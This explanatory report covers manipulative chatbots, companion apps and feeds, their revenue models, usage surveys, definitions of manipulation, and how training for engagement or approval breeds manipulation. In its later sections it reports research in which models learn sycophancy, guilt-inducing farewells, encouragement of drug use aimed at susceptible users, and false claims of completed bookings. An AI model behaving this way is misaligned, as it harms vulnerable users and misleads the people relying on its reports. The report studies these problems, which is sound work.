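# Manipulative AI systems: their effects on privacy and human relationships, and the legal and design responses

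## The systems, their users and how they make money

Manipulative AI systems are chatbots, companion apps and recommendation feeds that influence people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. A company may build one deliberately, or by accident when it trains a product to hold attention or win approval. Critics worry mainly about what these systems learn about their users and what they do to friendships, families and romance. Both worries have grown with the audience. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Legislators in Europe, China and many American states have begun to write rules for chatbots.

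### Three kinds of system

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot for almost any task involving language, from drafting a letter to explaining homework. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are familiar examples.

Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI let users talk to a character that has a name, a face and a temperament and plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. On Character.AI, people invent characters or choose among fictional figures and celebrities. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media, calls Character.AI the most popular companion platform among teenagers. The company stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links between the platform and teenagers' suicides.

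A recommendation feed, such as TikTok's or YouTube Shorts, ranks posts rather than conversing with the user. The software estimates how likely each person is to watch, like or share each available post, shows the most promising ones first, and uses the person's reaction to improve the next estimate. Demanuele and Arai, in *AI companions*, describe how companies add notifications, which bring people back, and endless scroll, which removes the friction that might have made them stop. They also contrast feeds, which make people crave attention and information from other people, with companion apps, which make people crave these from software they come to perceive as a person.

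The three kinds of system overlap. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction. But it concludes that the distinction is of little use to lawmakers, because the risks come from technology and design features that companion and general-purpose chatbots share. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas who was afraid of failing a chemistry test says he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Meta, Snapchat and TikTok also offer chatbots alongside their feeds.

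### How a chatbot produces its replies

Assistants and companion apps both run on a large language model, a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. The model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary. After "I had a terrible day at", for example, "work" gets a high probability, "school" a somewhat lower one and "cheese" one close to zero. The software uses these probabilities to pick an item, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. During training, developers feed the model books, websites and other writing, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually came next become more probable.

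JCOTS notes that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. A company therefore seldom writes the exact sentences its chatbot sends, and instead shapes the chatbot's tendencies in several ways.

One is training on human feedback. After its first training, a model can continue a text but is poor at conversation; it may answer a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. So developers ask people to compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Much of what makes chatbots pleasant and useful comes from this step, but it also ties their behaviour to what people like at the moment of judging. Demanuele and Arai point out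 that people tend to reward agreement over accuracy. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, add that developers usually train for approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product over long periods.

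A company can change how a model behaves without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that it places before the user's first message and usually hides from the user. Depending on the instructions, the same model can act as a terse legal researcher or a flirtatious character who never mentions being software. The company's control is incomplete, since a user's own instructions can sometimes override the prompt.

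Stored memory is also separate from the model, which retains nothing between conversations on its own. The app saves past chats, or short notes about them, and adds the relevant parts to the model's input before it replies. When a companion asks how the visit to your sister went, it is drawing on a saved record. Memory spares users from explaining themselves again in each conversation, but it also gives the provider a growing file on them.

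### Where the money comes from

Providers need income to cover the computing time that each reply uses. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who build on its models. Companion apps also make money from in-app purchases. These business models give providers different reasons to care how long users stay and how much they reveal.

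Advertising gives providers a reason both to keep people using a system for longer and to learn more about them, because extra time makes room for more advertisements and extra information helps the provider choose ones that work. Feeds have long made money this way, and chatbots are now starting to. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that OpenAI launched its advertising platform in February 2026 to help cover its AI costs. By the end of August the business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In December, OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates scale a short period up to a full year,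 so a shopping peak inflates them.

According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its placement checks help keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. Even with these limits, more visits bring in more money, and a provider has to examine a conversation to judge whether an advertisement suits it.

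A flat subscription gives the provider a reason to keep conversations short, because someone who sends a thousand messages a month costs more to serve than someone who sends ten and pays the same fee. But people cancel what they no longer use, so the provider benefits more from habitual use than from long sessions. Stored memory helps keep customers, because those who move to a rival leave behind a companion that has stored details about them. Some companies also use dark patterns, design features that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make and that benefit the provider. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found no clear information about what a subscription unlocks in Nomi and Replika, or about how to cancel one in Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu.

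All the apps in that evaluation also use in-app currencies. The user buys virtual money, spends it on items for the character or on more or better AI-generated content, and loses track of how much real money they have spent. Of the revenue models here, this one probably ties income most closely to the emotional course of a conversation, because the best time to sell a lonely person more conversation is when they most want it to continue.

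Business customers give companies the least reason to prolong use, since an employer who pays for an assistant wants the work done and gains nothing when staff spend longer on it than they need. Whatever the revenue model, companies also have a reason to collect personal detail because they can use conversations to train and refine their models. Demanuele and Arai see this as a motive for companion apps to keep people talking. These incentives do not prove that a given company acts on them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell subscriptions, for example, but only an examination of their products would show what either does to keep subscribers.

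### How many people use AI for companionship

Before a set of month-long trials on emotional dependence, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and AI designed for companionship accounted for 5%. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have tried it. The participants had signed up to talk with an AI for a study, so they may be keener on it than the general public.

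American figures are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half of them use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. Only 10% use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap with the British figure of one third. Kirk and colleagues grouped three purposes together, including "social interaction", which might include casual joking with ChatGPT, while Pew asked about support and companionship separately.

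Wording matters even more in surveys of teenagers. The most widely cited figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, published in July 2025, which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time, which included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. Only about a third of the teenagers had used these tools for social interaction and relationships, a category that included conversation practice and role-play. A few months later, Pew asked 1,458 teenagers narrower questions. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64% used chatbots, 16% had held casual conversations with them and 12% had sought emotional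 support or advice.

The newest American figures, from October 2026, come from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had also used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular ones require users to be 13. Those who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of the teenagers who use AI enjoy it "a lot". Feeds still take up more of the day than AI. Common Sense Media (2026) found in the same survey that short-form video had the highest daily participation of any activity, and that a typical teenager spent about eight hours a day on screen entertainment.

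The most detailed source on personal conversations with AI is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 that March. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, including 8% who do so weekly and another 5% daily. That is roughly a third of all the children surveyed, and about one in nine do so at least weekly. When asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

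Other surveys have found both higher and lower rates. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 American school students, and OPB reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in times of stress, loneliness or anxiety. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in a recent study in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, which is a much narrower use than talking about one's feelings. In the United States, emotional use seems to be a minority habit among young people, and regular emotional use less common still. Averages obscure heavy use, however, and Demanuele and Arai cite early reports that active users of Character.AI spend two hours a day there.

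### An evening with a companion app

Ruth, an invented user, is a 34-year-old who moved to a new city in the spring and subscribes to a companion app. She has named her character Tom.

At ten past nine, Ruth gets a message from her chatbot, Tom, saying that it has been thinking about her. The software sent it at the hour when she usually replies, so it is already influencing her before she types anything. She opens the app and writes that work was awful. Tom asks whether it was her manager again, using a detail from stored memory. It is pleasant to have such details remembered, and this alone can be enough for attachment to begin. Ruth explains at length. By half past nine, the provider has records of her manager's name, her salary and the fact that she has not been sleeping. The provider may also be able to infer things she never stated, such as a low mood that has lasted for weeks.

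Ruth asks an AI system whether she should resign. The reply might set out her savings, her notice period and the state of the job market, which are reasons she can examine and reject. Or it might tell her that she deserves better and should trust her instincts, because warm agreement scored well in training. Ruth would have trouble telling which she was getting, since both can have the same kind tone.

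Tom then says that a former boss treated him the same way, although he never had a boss. Kirk and colleagues classify such claims of lived experience, along with simulated emotion and gradual self-disclosure, as relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a social bond. Ruth knows that Tom is software, but she still feels a little less alone. She spends the next 15 minutes rehearsing what she will say to her manager in the morning, which may do her real good.

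The app now offers a voice message from Tom for forty gems. She has twenty-five, and the smallest pack on sale contains a hundred.

When Ruth writes at 10:45 p.m. that she needs to sleep, the app can simply say good night, or it can say that Tom, her AI companion, will be sad without her. If it says Tom will be sad, she may stay another ten minutes to console him. Demanuele and Arai attribute lines like this to many companion bots. Either way, the app saves the conversation, and tomorrow's notification can ask how the talk with her manager went.

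## What counts as manipulation

When Tom writes that he will be sad without Ruth, many people would call the line manipulative. Philosophers disagree about why, and under one influential definition it may not be manipulation. The choice of definition determines what an evaluator or a court has to look for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about where harmful manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins.

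### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes manipulation as interfering with how people make decisions, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and reasons and leaves them free to say no. In the paper's example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to stay late. She can point out that customers shop later in summer, so the team would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Her staff can weigh these reasons and still go home. If she threatens to fire everyone who leaves, she coerces them by removing every acceptable option except staying. People under coercion still understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in.

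Deceiving people means making them believe something false. The manager would deceive her staff if she threatened to fire them without having the power to do so. Most writers on AI treat deception as one form of manipulation, but manipulation does not require a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by describing real, recent crashes.

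A nudge predictably alters what people choose by changing how options appear, without forbidding any of them or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level, and a surgeon nudges patients by telling them that 90% survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to choose one framing or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers a counterexample: passengers on a packed subway train cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Some nudges probably do manipulate, but which ones depends on the definition of manipulation.

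### Four definitions

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it, or if it undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. For example, a smoker who sees a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet roughly understands what it is for. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the smoker would be wrong about its purpose and the influence would be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds that online manipulation influences people "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". *Online Manipulation* treats targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities as the usual means of manipulation, but only hiddenness as strictly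 necessary.

The obvious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people often manipulate openly. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly how frightened her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She knows exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues accept that if she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason and her father did not manipulate her.

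In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. These ideals are the manipulator's own, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* points out, so a man who spreads a panic that he sincerely shares does not manipulate anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the approach influencer-centred for this kind of reason. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Noggle's early definition does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which can work without creating any false belief or unsuitable emotion. His 2025 version therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing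 a mistake, and counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. An influencer manipulates someone when he tries to get them to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons for it. A salesman who knows that a car suits a buyer still manipulates him by appealing to his vanity if he would have made that appeal whether or not it revealed the reasons to buy the car. The definition is meant to be morally neutral. Parents who trick a toddler into wearing a coat are manipulating the child, and Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible.

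El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote their definition for the outputs of AI systems. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to lead users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does so "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information".
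3. It is likely to undermine the "cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of their decision-making.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Rationally persuasive outputs also meet the first condition, but they work through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The definition does not mention intention, and because it says "likely", an output can count as manipulative even if it changes nobody's mind. According to the paper, a single conversation often mixes manipulation and rational persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also shame the client about his body.

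Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation by necessary and sufficient conditions. They treat it as a cluster of features, only some of which are present in any given case. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes this approach to AI. Its taxonomy includes covertness, exploitation of weaknesses and personalisation, but does not require all of them.

### Four cases

Consider four messages, and suppose for the moment that someone at each company chose the message knowingly.

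- A shopping assistant infers that a man is afraid of burglars. Beside an advertisement for alarms, it shows him the true number of break-ins in his district, because the number matches his fear.
- A companion app tells a user who wants to log off that it will miss her.
- A budgeting app moves 5% of each wage into savings unless the user changes the setting. A notice explains that the company chose this default because most people leave defaults alone.
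- A bot on a local forum makes an accurate, well-reasoned case for a new road. A construction company pays for the bot and keeps this secret.

| Definition | Burglary figure | Companion's farewell | Savings default | Sponsored bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, unless he knows why he sees it | Only if the company's purpose is hidden | No | Yes |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | If it makes his fear excessive | Yes | Usually no | If a false belief about the source helps persuade |
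| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps permissibly | If a bad argument would have done just as well |
| Manipulative output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | If it distorts his view of the risk | Yes | Probably not | If the bot poses as independent |

The burglary figure resembles a real controversy from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about targeting advertisements at teenagers when they felt worthless or insecure. Facebook denied targeting advertisements in this way. Susser and colleagues call the practice clearly manipulative, since few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. Klenk imagines a target who does know, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands exactly how they reached her, but still begins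 to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation has to be hidden, then her expertise means she is not being manipulated, which seems wrong.

An experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) partly supports both sides. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and some of them saw its tactics and incentives as they chatted. This group's beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective than those of the other participants. Much of the chatbot's influence therefore seems to have depended on secrecy, although the interface also explained how each tactic works, which may have helped people resist. Some influence remained even when people could see the tactics, as Klenk would expect.

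For Noggle, the truth of the burglary figure does little to settle whether the man was manipulated. It matters more whether his fear fits the facts, as it does if break-ins are common and his lock is flimsy. El-Sayed and colleagues put more weight on how the risk is presented. A burglary rate compared with those of other districts informs him, while a vivid story about one family may make burglary seem far more common than it is.

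The companion's farewell is an open appeal, much like the father's. The user may not realise that the company kept the line because it lengthens conversations, and under Susser and colleagues' definition, only this could make the farewell manipulation. It fits the other definitions more directly. The company believes its software cannot miss anyone, so it is using a claim it considers false to try to produce guilt it considers unwarranted. It also does not care whether the user has any reason to stay.

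Only Klenk's definition classifies the savings default as manipulation. The notice explains how the default works but gives no reason to save, and Klenk says well-meaning designers manipulate when they do not care whether their method reveals such reasons. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the default exploits a bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, but an honest notice and an easy way to opt out probably protect the user's judgement. Noggle's later definition might also include the default when saving is a mistake, for instance if the user has expensive credit card debt.

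The hidden-influence definition becomes the strictest when applied to the sponsored bot. As with the alcohol lobby's photographs, readers make a false assumption, in this case that a neighbour is talking. Under the other definitions, the quality of the bot's argument also matters, and the argument is good. A reader can check every claim in it, but if she doesn't know who paid for it, she has less reason to ask what the bot left out.

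### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Now suppose that nobody wrote the companion's farewell. The developers trained the app to keep conversations going, and the line became common because people who saw it stayed. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. To manipulate people is to influence them intentionally.
2. An intention requires a mind that wants an outcome and acts to bring it about.
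3. A chatbot has no such mind.
4. So the chatbot does not manipulate the user.
5. The developers neither intended nor foresaw the line.
6. So the developers do not manipulate her either, and nobody does.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, because they think accidental influences do not threaten people's sense that their decisions are their own. This implies that an AI system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. That conclusion is hard to accept, since the user reads the same words and loses the same hour of sleep as if a cynical copywriter had written them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) identifies the same difficulty for accounts, like Noggle's, that treat manipulation as trickery.

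Human examples cast doubt on the premise that manipulation requires intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. This makes them feel guilty, and Joan manipulates them without consciously meaning to. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how. El-Sayed and colleagues do not require intention at all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise allows that AI manipulation may arise from a badly specified training objective, from personalisation that builds trust, or from design that keeps users engaged. However, a system that tries actions at random in order to learn might accidentally send one covert, harmful message, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax.

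They also offer a way around the second premise. Under their functional definition, a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a more specific test, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also adopts. It requires that other actions were available, that the system can detect the result, that it predicts the action will cause the result, and that the result benefits it. The companion could have written a plain good night. It may register whether the user stays, and its training rewards longer conversations. Whether it predicts that the farewell will keep her there is much harder to establish, because nobody can simply read a language model's predictions off its internals. An evaluator might instead watch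 how the app adapts. If guilt stopped keeping users in the conversation and the retrained app switched to cliffhangers, the farewell would seem much less likely to be accidental.

Carroll and colleagues discuss four criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Even without intent, the farewell can meet the other three. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, even if it never learns to influence them. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they cannot say whether people must be unaware of the system's method, its training or its existence. Under one proposal they review, a system harms someone if that person would have been better off without its action. That comparison is difficult for a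 recommendation feed, since the alternative might be random posts, a competitor's feed or no feed.

Another reply is to accept that the chatbot has no intentions and consider the company's instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intention to an AI system on the basis of its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the system's foreseeable effects. Counting foreseeable effects as intention goes well beyond the word's usual meaning, and sounds more like negligence. Klenk's definition gives much the same result without broadening the meaning of intention. The developers did aim at longer conversations, and if they did not care how the app achieved them, they manipulated the user without having thought of the chatbot's line.

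### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which manipulation can harm. Process harm lies in the way someone is influenced, when the manipulator tries to subvert the person's capacity to reason instead of respecting it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that goes against their interests. A user who reads the farewell, rolls her eyes and goes to bed has therefore escaped outcome harm.

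Whether influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it causes harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who rationally persuades a child to eat a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A friend might also use a manipulative trick to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner. Many philosophers would call the trick wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act even if the benefit outweighs it, since an honest way of helping her would have been better.

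Susser and colleagues hold that an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. In this respect they compare manipulation to deception and contrast it with lying, since a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. They therefore also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate. Klenk finds it odd that a buyer could change what a salesman did by seeing through his trick. Requiring success also suggests that people who fail to notice a trick are partly to blame for it. The philosopher Claudia Mills argues that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". This is a reason to side with Klenk, because a person who uses reasons this way has treated someone as a device even if the attempt fails.

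Sophie Gibert, another philosopher, disagrees. She holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so a failed attempt would wrong the user only if the attempt itself infringed such a right. The failed farewell is even harder to condemn if nobody intended it, because then nobody took a disrespectful attitude towards her. Any wrong was probably the company's decision to expose her and the app's other users to a product likely to undermine their judgement.

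Evaluators have a more practical reason to count failed attempts, because before release they can reliably observe how a model behaves but not how it will affect millions of people. Akbulut and colleagues measure attempts and effects separately, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict their success. European law, by contrast, prohibits manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

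### What an evaluator or regulator would have to prove

Defining manipulation as hidden influence requires the most evidence. An investigator would have to show that the user was unaware of the influence, that someone meant to hide it, and that it affected the user's decision. Susser and colleagues concede that evidence of the effect may be impossible to obtain, so they prefer to judge the practices themselves. Awareness is also difficult to measure, because asking people whether a system tried to influence them can prompt them to say yes.

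Applying Noggle's 1996 definition requires evidence of what the influencer considered true or fitting. An email in which a manager calls an AI system's farewell message "fake but effective" would be enough, but few investigators will find one. An objective standard removes the need to establish motives, but someone must then decide which responses are fitting, such as how afraid of burglars a person should be.

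For Klenk, the crucial evidence is how the company chose its method. If it tested twenty farewells, recorded only how long users stayed, and kept the one with the longest stays, that would be strong evidence of carelessness. The investigator would need access to the company's records, but would not have to show that the farewell misled or delayed anyone.

An evaluator can apply El-Sayed and colleagues' definition using transcripts and experiments, without access to anyone's motives, which makes it the most practical of the four for testing a model before release. It is hard to decide when an appeal to emotion degrades someone's judgement, because sound reasoning often takes emotion into account.

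A regulator may not need a general definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes it is enough to identify the feature people object to and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For the sponsored bot, that feature is the secret payment, and a rule against it would require proving only who paid and whether readers could tell.

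## How training for engagement or approval produces manipulation

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people even if its developers neither programmed nor wanted it to. Training raises whatever number the developers reward. Ideally that number would measure the user's welfare, but welfare can't be measured from a conversation, so developers reward a proxy they can count, such as clicks, thumbs-up ratings or minutes spent in the app. A proxy seems sensible because it often rises when users are better off, but it can also rise when they are worse off.

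### From a proxy to a tactic

Suppose a companion app trains its model on session length. The model picks its words partly at random, so most of its goodnights are plain, but a few happen to sound hurt. The app records how long each user stays after a reply, and training makes replies followed by longer stays more probable. If users stay longer after the hurt goodnights, the updated model sounds hurt more often, and some of its new variations are more plaintive than any before. If those also keep users longer, the next round of training reinforces them.

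No one checks why users stay, so someone who kept talking because the conversation helped her counts as much as someone who felt guilty about leaving. This is close to what Klenk means by careless influence.

Carroll and colleagues give reasons why a model may never act on an incentive to manipulate. Training may be too short or the data too sparse for it to find the tactic, and a system with little power over people has little to gain from manipulating them. The period over which developers add up the reward also matters. A feed cannot make anyone addicted with a single video, but a system rewarded for a whole month of viewing could learn to start people on a long series, which they then keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

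### Feedback and welfare as separate objectives

Let *x* stand for a user and their message, and *y* for the model's reply. The user's feedback is *F*(*x*, *y*), and the reply's effect on their welfare is *W*(*x*, *y*). A policy is the rule by which the model chooses replies. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected feedback, E[*F*(*x*, *y*)], the average over all users and replies. Users would want the policy with the highest E[*W*(*x*, *y*)].

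In an invented example, 1,000 people each ask a chatbot whether to bet their redundancy pay on a football match. Twenty are susceptible to encouragement, and the other 980 are ordinary users. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible ones. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 30% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Honest advice raises anyone's welfare by one point. Encouragement lowers a susceptible user's welfare by ten points but an ordinary user's by only one, since most ordinary users will ignore it.

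| Policy | Thumbs-up | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 792 | 1,000 |
| Encourages everyone | 312 | −1,180 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 802 | 780 |

The last policy gets the most thumbs-up, ten more than honesty does, but 20 people lose a total of 220 points of welfare as a result. On the company's dashboard, approval would rise from 79.2% to 80.2%, which looks like a modest improvement.

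Making the susceptible group smaller doesn't remove the incentive, because encouraging even one such person among the thousand still raises expected approval slightly. The model's ability to recognise susceptible users matters more. If every message looked alike, the model would have to treat everyone the same way, and honesty would earn far more approval than encouragement. With these numbers, encouraging a user raises expected approval as soon as the model has evidence that the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Long confessional messages and stored memory can supply that evidence.

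### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Sycophancy is the best-studied case. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it worse.

The bias starts when raters compare replies. When a user has stated something false, some replies agree and others correct the mistake. If raters tend to prefer the agreeing replies, even by a little, the reward model usually learns to score agreement higher. Training then amplifies this preference. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

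Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 30% of the time before training, agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and *β* is 2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would still agree less than 3% of the time afterward. Training therefore does the most damage where the model's answers were already inconsistent.

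Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Having a chatbot draft more replies and keep the highest-scoring one made it more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the others. Across all the prompts, however, a chatbot that had gone through full preference training was more sycophantic than the version without it.

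The paper also conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception. Nobody has confirmed this yet, but thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from the people who wrote the messages.

### The Chai experiments

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which the company behind the companion app Chai deliberately optimized for engagement. The team started with GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, and tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model on millions of conversation fragments to predict whether a user would keep writing. Without retraining the chatbot, the app had it draft four replies to each message and sent the one that the second model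 rated most likely to keep the user writing.

Conversations with the best versions were up to 70% longer than those with the same chatbot without the selection step. Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for 30 days and compared three targets for the second model.

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
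| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain makes it 13%.

Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as aiming for length did. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an older chatbot. People who had very long sessions with it returned for fewer sessions, though this is only a correlation. When Irvine and colleagues selected replies likely to earn the top star rating, conversations grew by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

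The Chai tests show that a company can easily raise engagement, but not that it did so through manipulation. The researchers recorded nothing about users' welfare, and people may have stayed because the stories were better.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model does to earn approval. They used simulated users, since collecting feedback from real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, to produce more of what got good ratings and less of what got bad ones. They repeated this over several rounds, in four settings:

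- In therapy-talk, a user confides a destructive wish, such as returning to drugs, and rewards support for it.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but its booking tool fails. The user cannot see the error.
- In action-advice, an undecided user asks whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, the wording of a question reveals the user's opinion.

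The model behaved well at the start in nearly all of these. Within a few rounds, it encouraged theft and drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of smoking. In the booking task, it announced bookings that did not exist. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is hardly realistic for therapy-talk. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of these users prefer sound advice. They left a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave each user a short description that hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage that group's destructive wishes while advising everyone else properly. This is the policy in the last row of the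 betting example. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible, a label that could have made them too easy to spot.

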